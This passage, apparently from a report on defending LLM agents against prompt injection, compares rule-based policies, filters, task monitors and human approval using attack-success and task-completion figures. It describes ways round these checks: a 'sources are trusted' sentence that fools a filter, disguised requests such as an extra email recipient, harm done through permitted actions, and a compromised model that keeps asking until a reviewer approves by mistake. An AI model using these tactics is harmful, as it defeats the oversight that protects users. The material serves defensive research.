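| PIGuard (filter) | 1.2% | 18.8% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| PromptArmor (filter) | 8.0% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| ATrust (filter) | 1.2% | 66.8% | 4.4% | 61.1% |

CaMeL derives its rules from the user's request, which the attacker cannot change. It stopped every attack, but on AgentDyn the agent completed no tasks. Agents using the filters PIGuard and PromptArmor did almost as badly there, so the choice between rules and filters does not by itself explain the loss of usefulness. ATrust kept the agent much more useful because it removed parts of a page instead of the whole page. With Kimi-K2.5, the strongest undefended agent in the study, ATrust cut successful attacks on AgentDyn from 11.7% to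 1.3% and raised completed tasks from 54.2% to 70.5%.

ATrust's training and its growing context both lowered the attack success rate. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attacks on AgentDyn succeeded 3.6% of the time against the full version of ATrust. The rate was 14.0% when ATrust could compare each result only with the user's original request, and 35.1% when a much larger model without the special training chose the pieces.

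ATrust is a model that reads the attacker's text, so that text can still influence it. Adding one sentence to the attack saying that the following sources were trusted and useful raised the success rate from 3.6% to 12.1%. Using an automated search for better wording instead raised it to 8.3%. Both rates are well below the 50.2% without a defence, but an attacker who can try many times would probably get through.

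### Enforced checks, filters and human approval

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared the two kinds of defence using the same test of success. They ran two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through 156 attacks for each defence. One defence was a monitor that allows only what the user's task requires. The smaller model attempted the attacker's action in 64% of cases and the larger in 84%, but the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks respectively. The other defence, a filter that marks untrusted text and adds a detector, let through 12% of attacks on the smaller model and none on the larger one.

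The filter therefore beat the monitor on the larger model, but the attacks were fixed, and many filters that stop fixed attacks fail against adaptive ones. Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated a persistent attacker who defeated every filter, but the simulation assumed that filters weaken with each attempt, and the larger model's results did not fit that assumption. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) provides more direct evidence, because it tested adaptive attacks against agents whose permitted behaviour was fixed before they read any outside text. No attack succeeded in four sets of tasks with two models, while a prompt-based filter sometimes failed in three of the four sets. The policies in that test were correct by design, and the agents still lost some usefulness on banking tasks.

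Real policies contain mistakes. Of 33 ways to disguise a forbidden request, such as adding an extra recipient to an email, a simple list of allowed tools would admit 27. Basic parameter checks would admit 18, more careful checks would admit 6, and the task-specific monitor would admit 1. A policy can also be too strict. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) found in field tests that very narrow policies made agents so much less useful that developers switched the protection off. This is another reason to weigh lost usefulness from the beginning.

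Even a perfect policy leaves some harm possible. Aljumaily and colleagues found that the attacks a good monitor did not stop used permitted actions, such as putting a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write. At the desk, a customer's mail is both the request and the attacker's way in, so the company cannot refuse to read it. A rule about database queries does not help the mail agent judge whether a complaint is genuine. A filter can reduce the harm that no permission rule covers. It can also keep the agents working during an attack, as the Observer did, but the company should not count it as closing a route.

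In the simulation, adding a filter to the strictest monitor cut the success rate of single disguised attacks from about 4% to 0.3%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 98% to 93%. A fully compromised model still achieved something unauthorised in 23% of cases, though none of those actions was severe.

Human approval behaved similarly in the simulation, which relied on assumptions about how reviewers tire and make mistakes. Behind the monitor, human review of actions that followed untrusted text lowered the average harm from a compromised model from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. Without a monitor, approval failed completely against a model that kept asking. Even a reviewer who never tired let a severe action through in 92.6% of cases, because each request had a small chance of being approved by mistake. An automatic limit on requests restored some protection.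 If the desk's staff had to approve unusual replies, the company would need to cap how many approval requests one ticket could generate.
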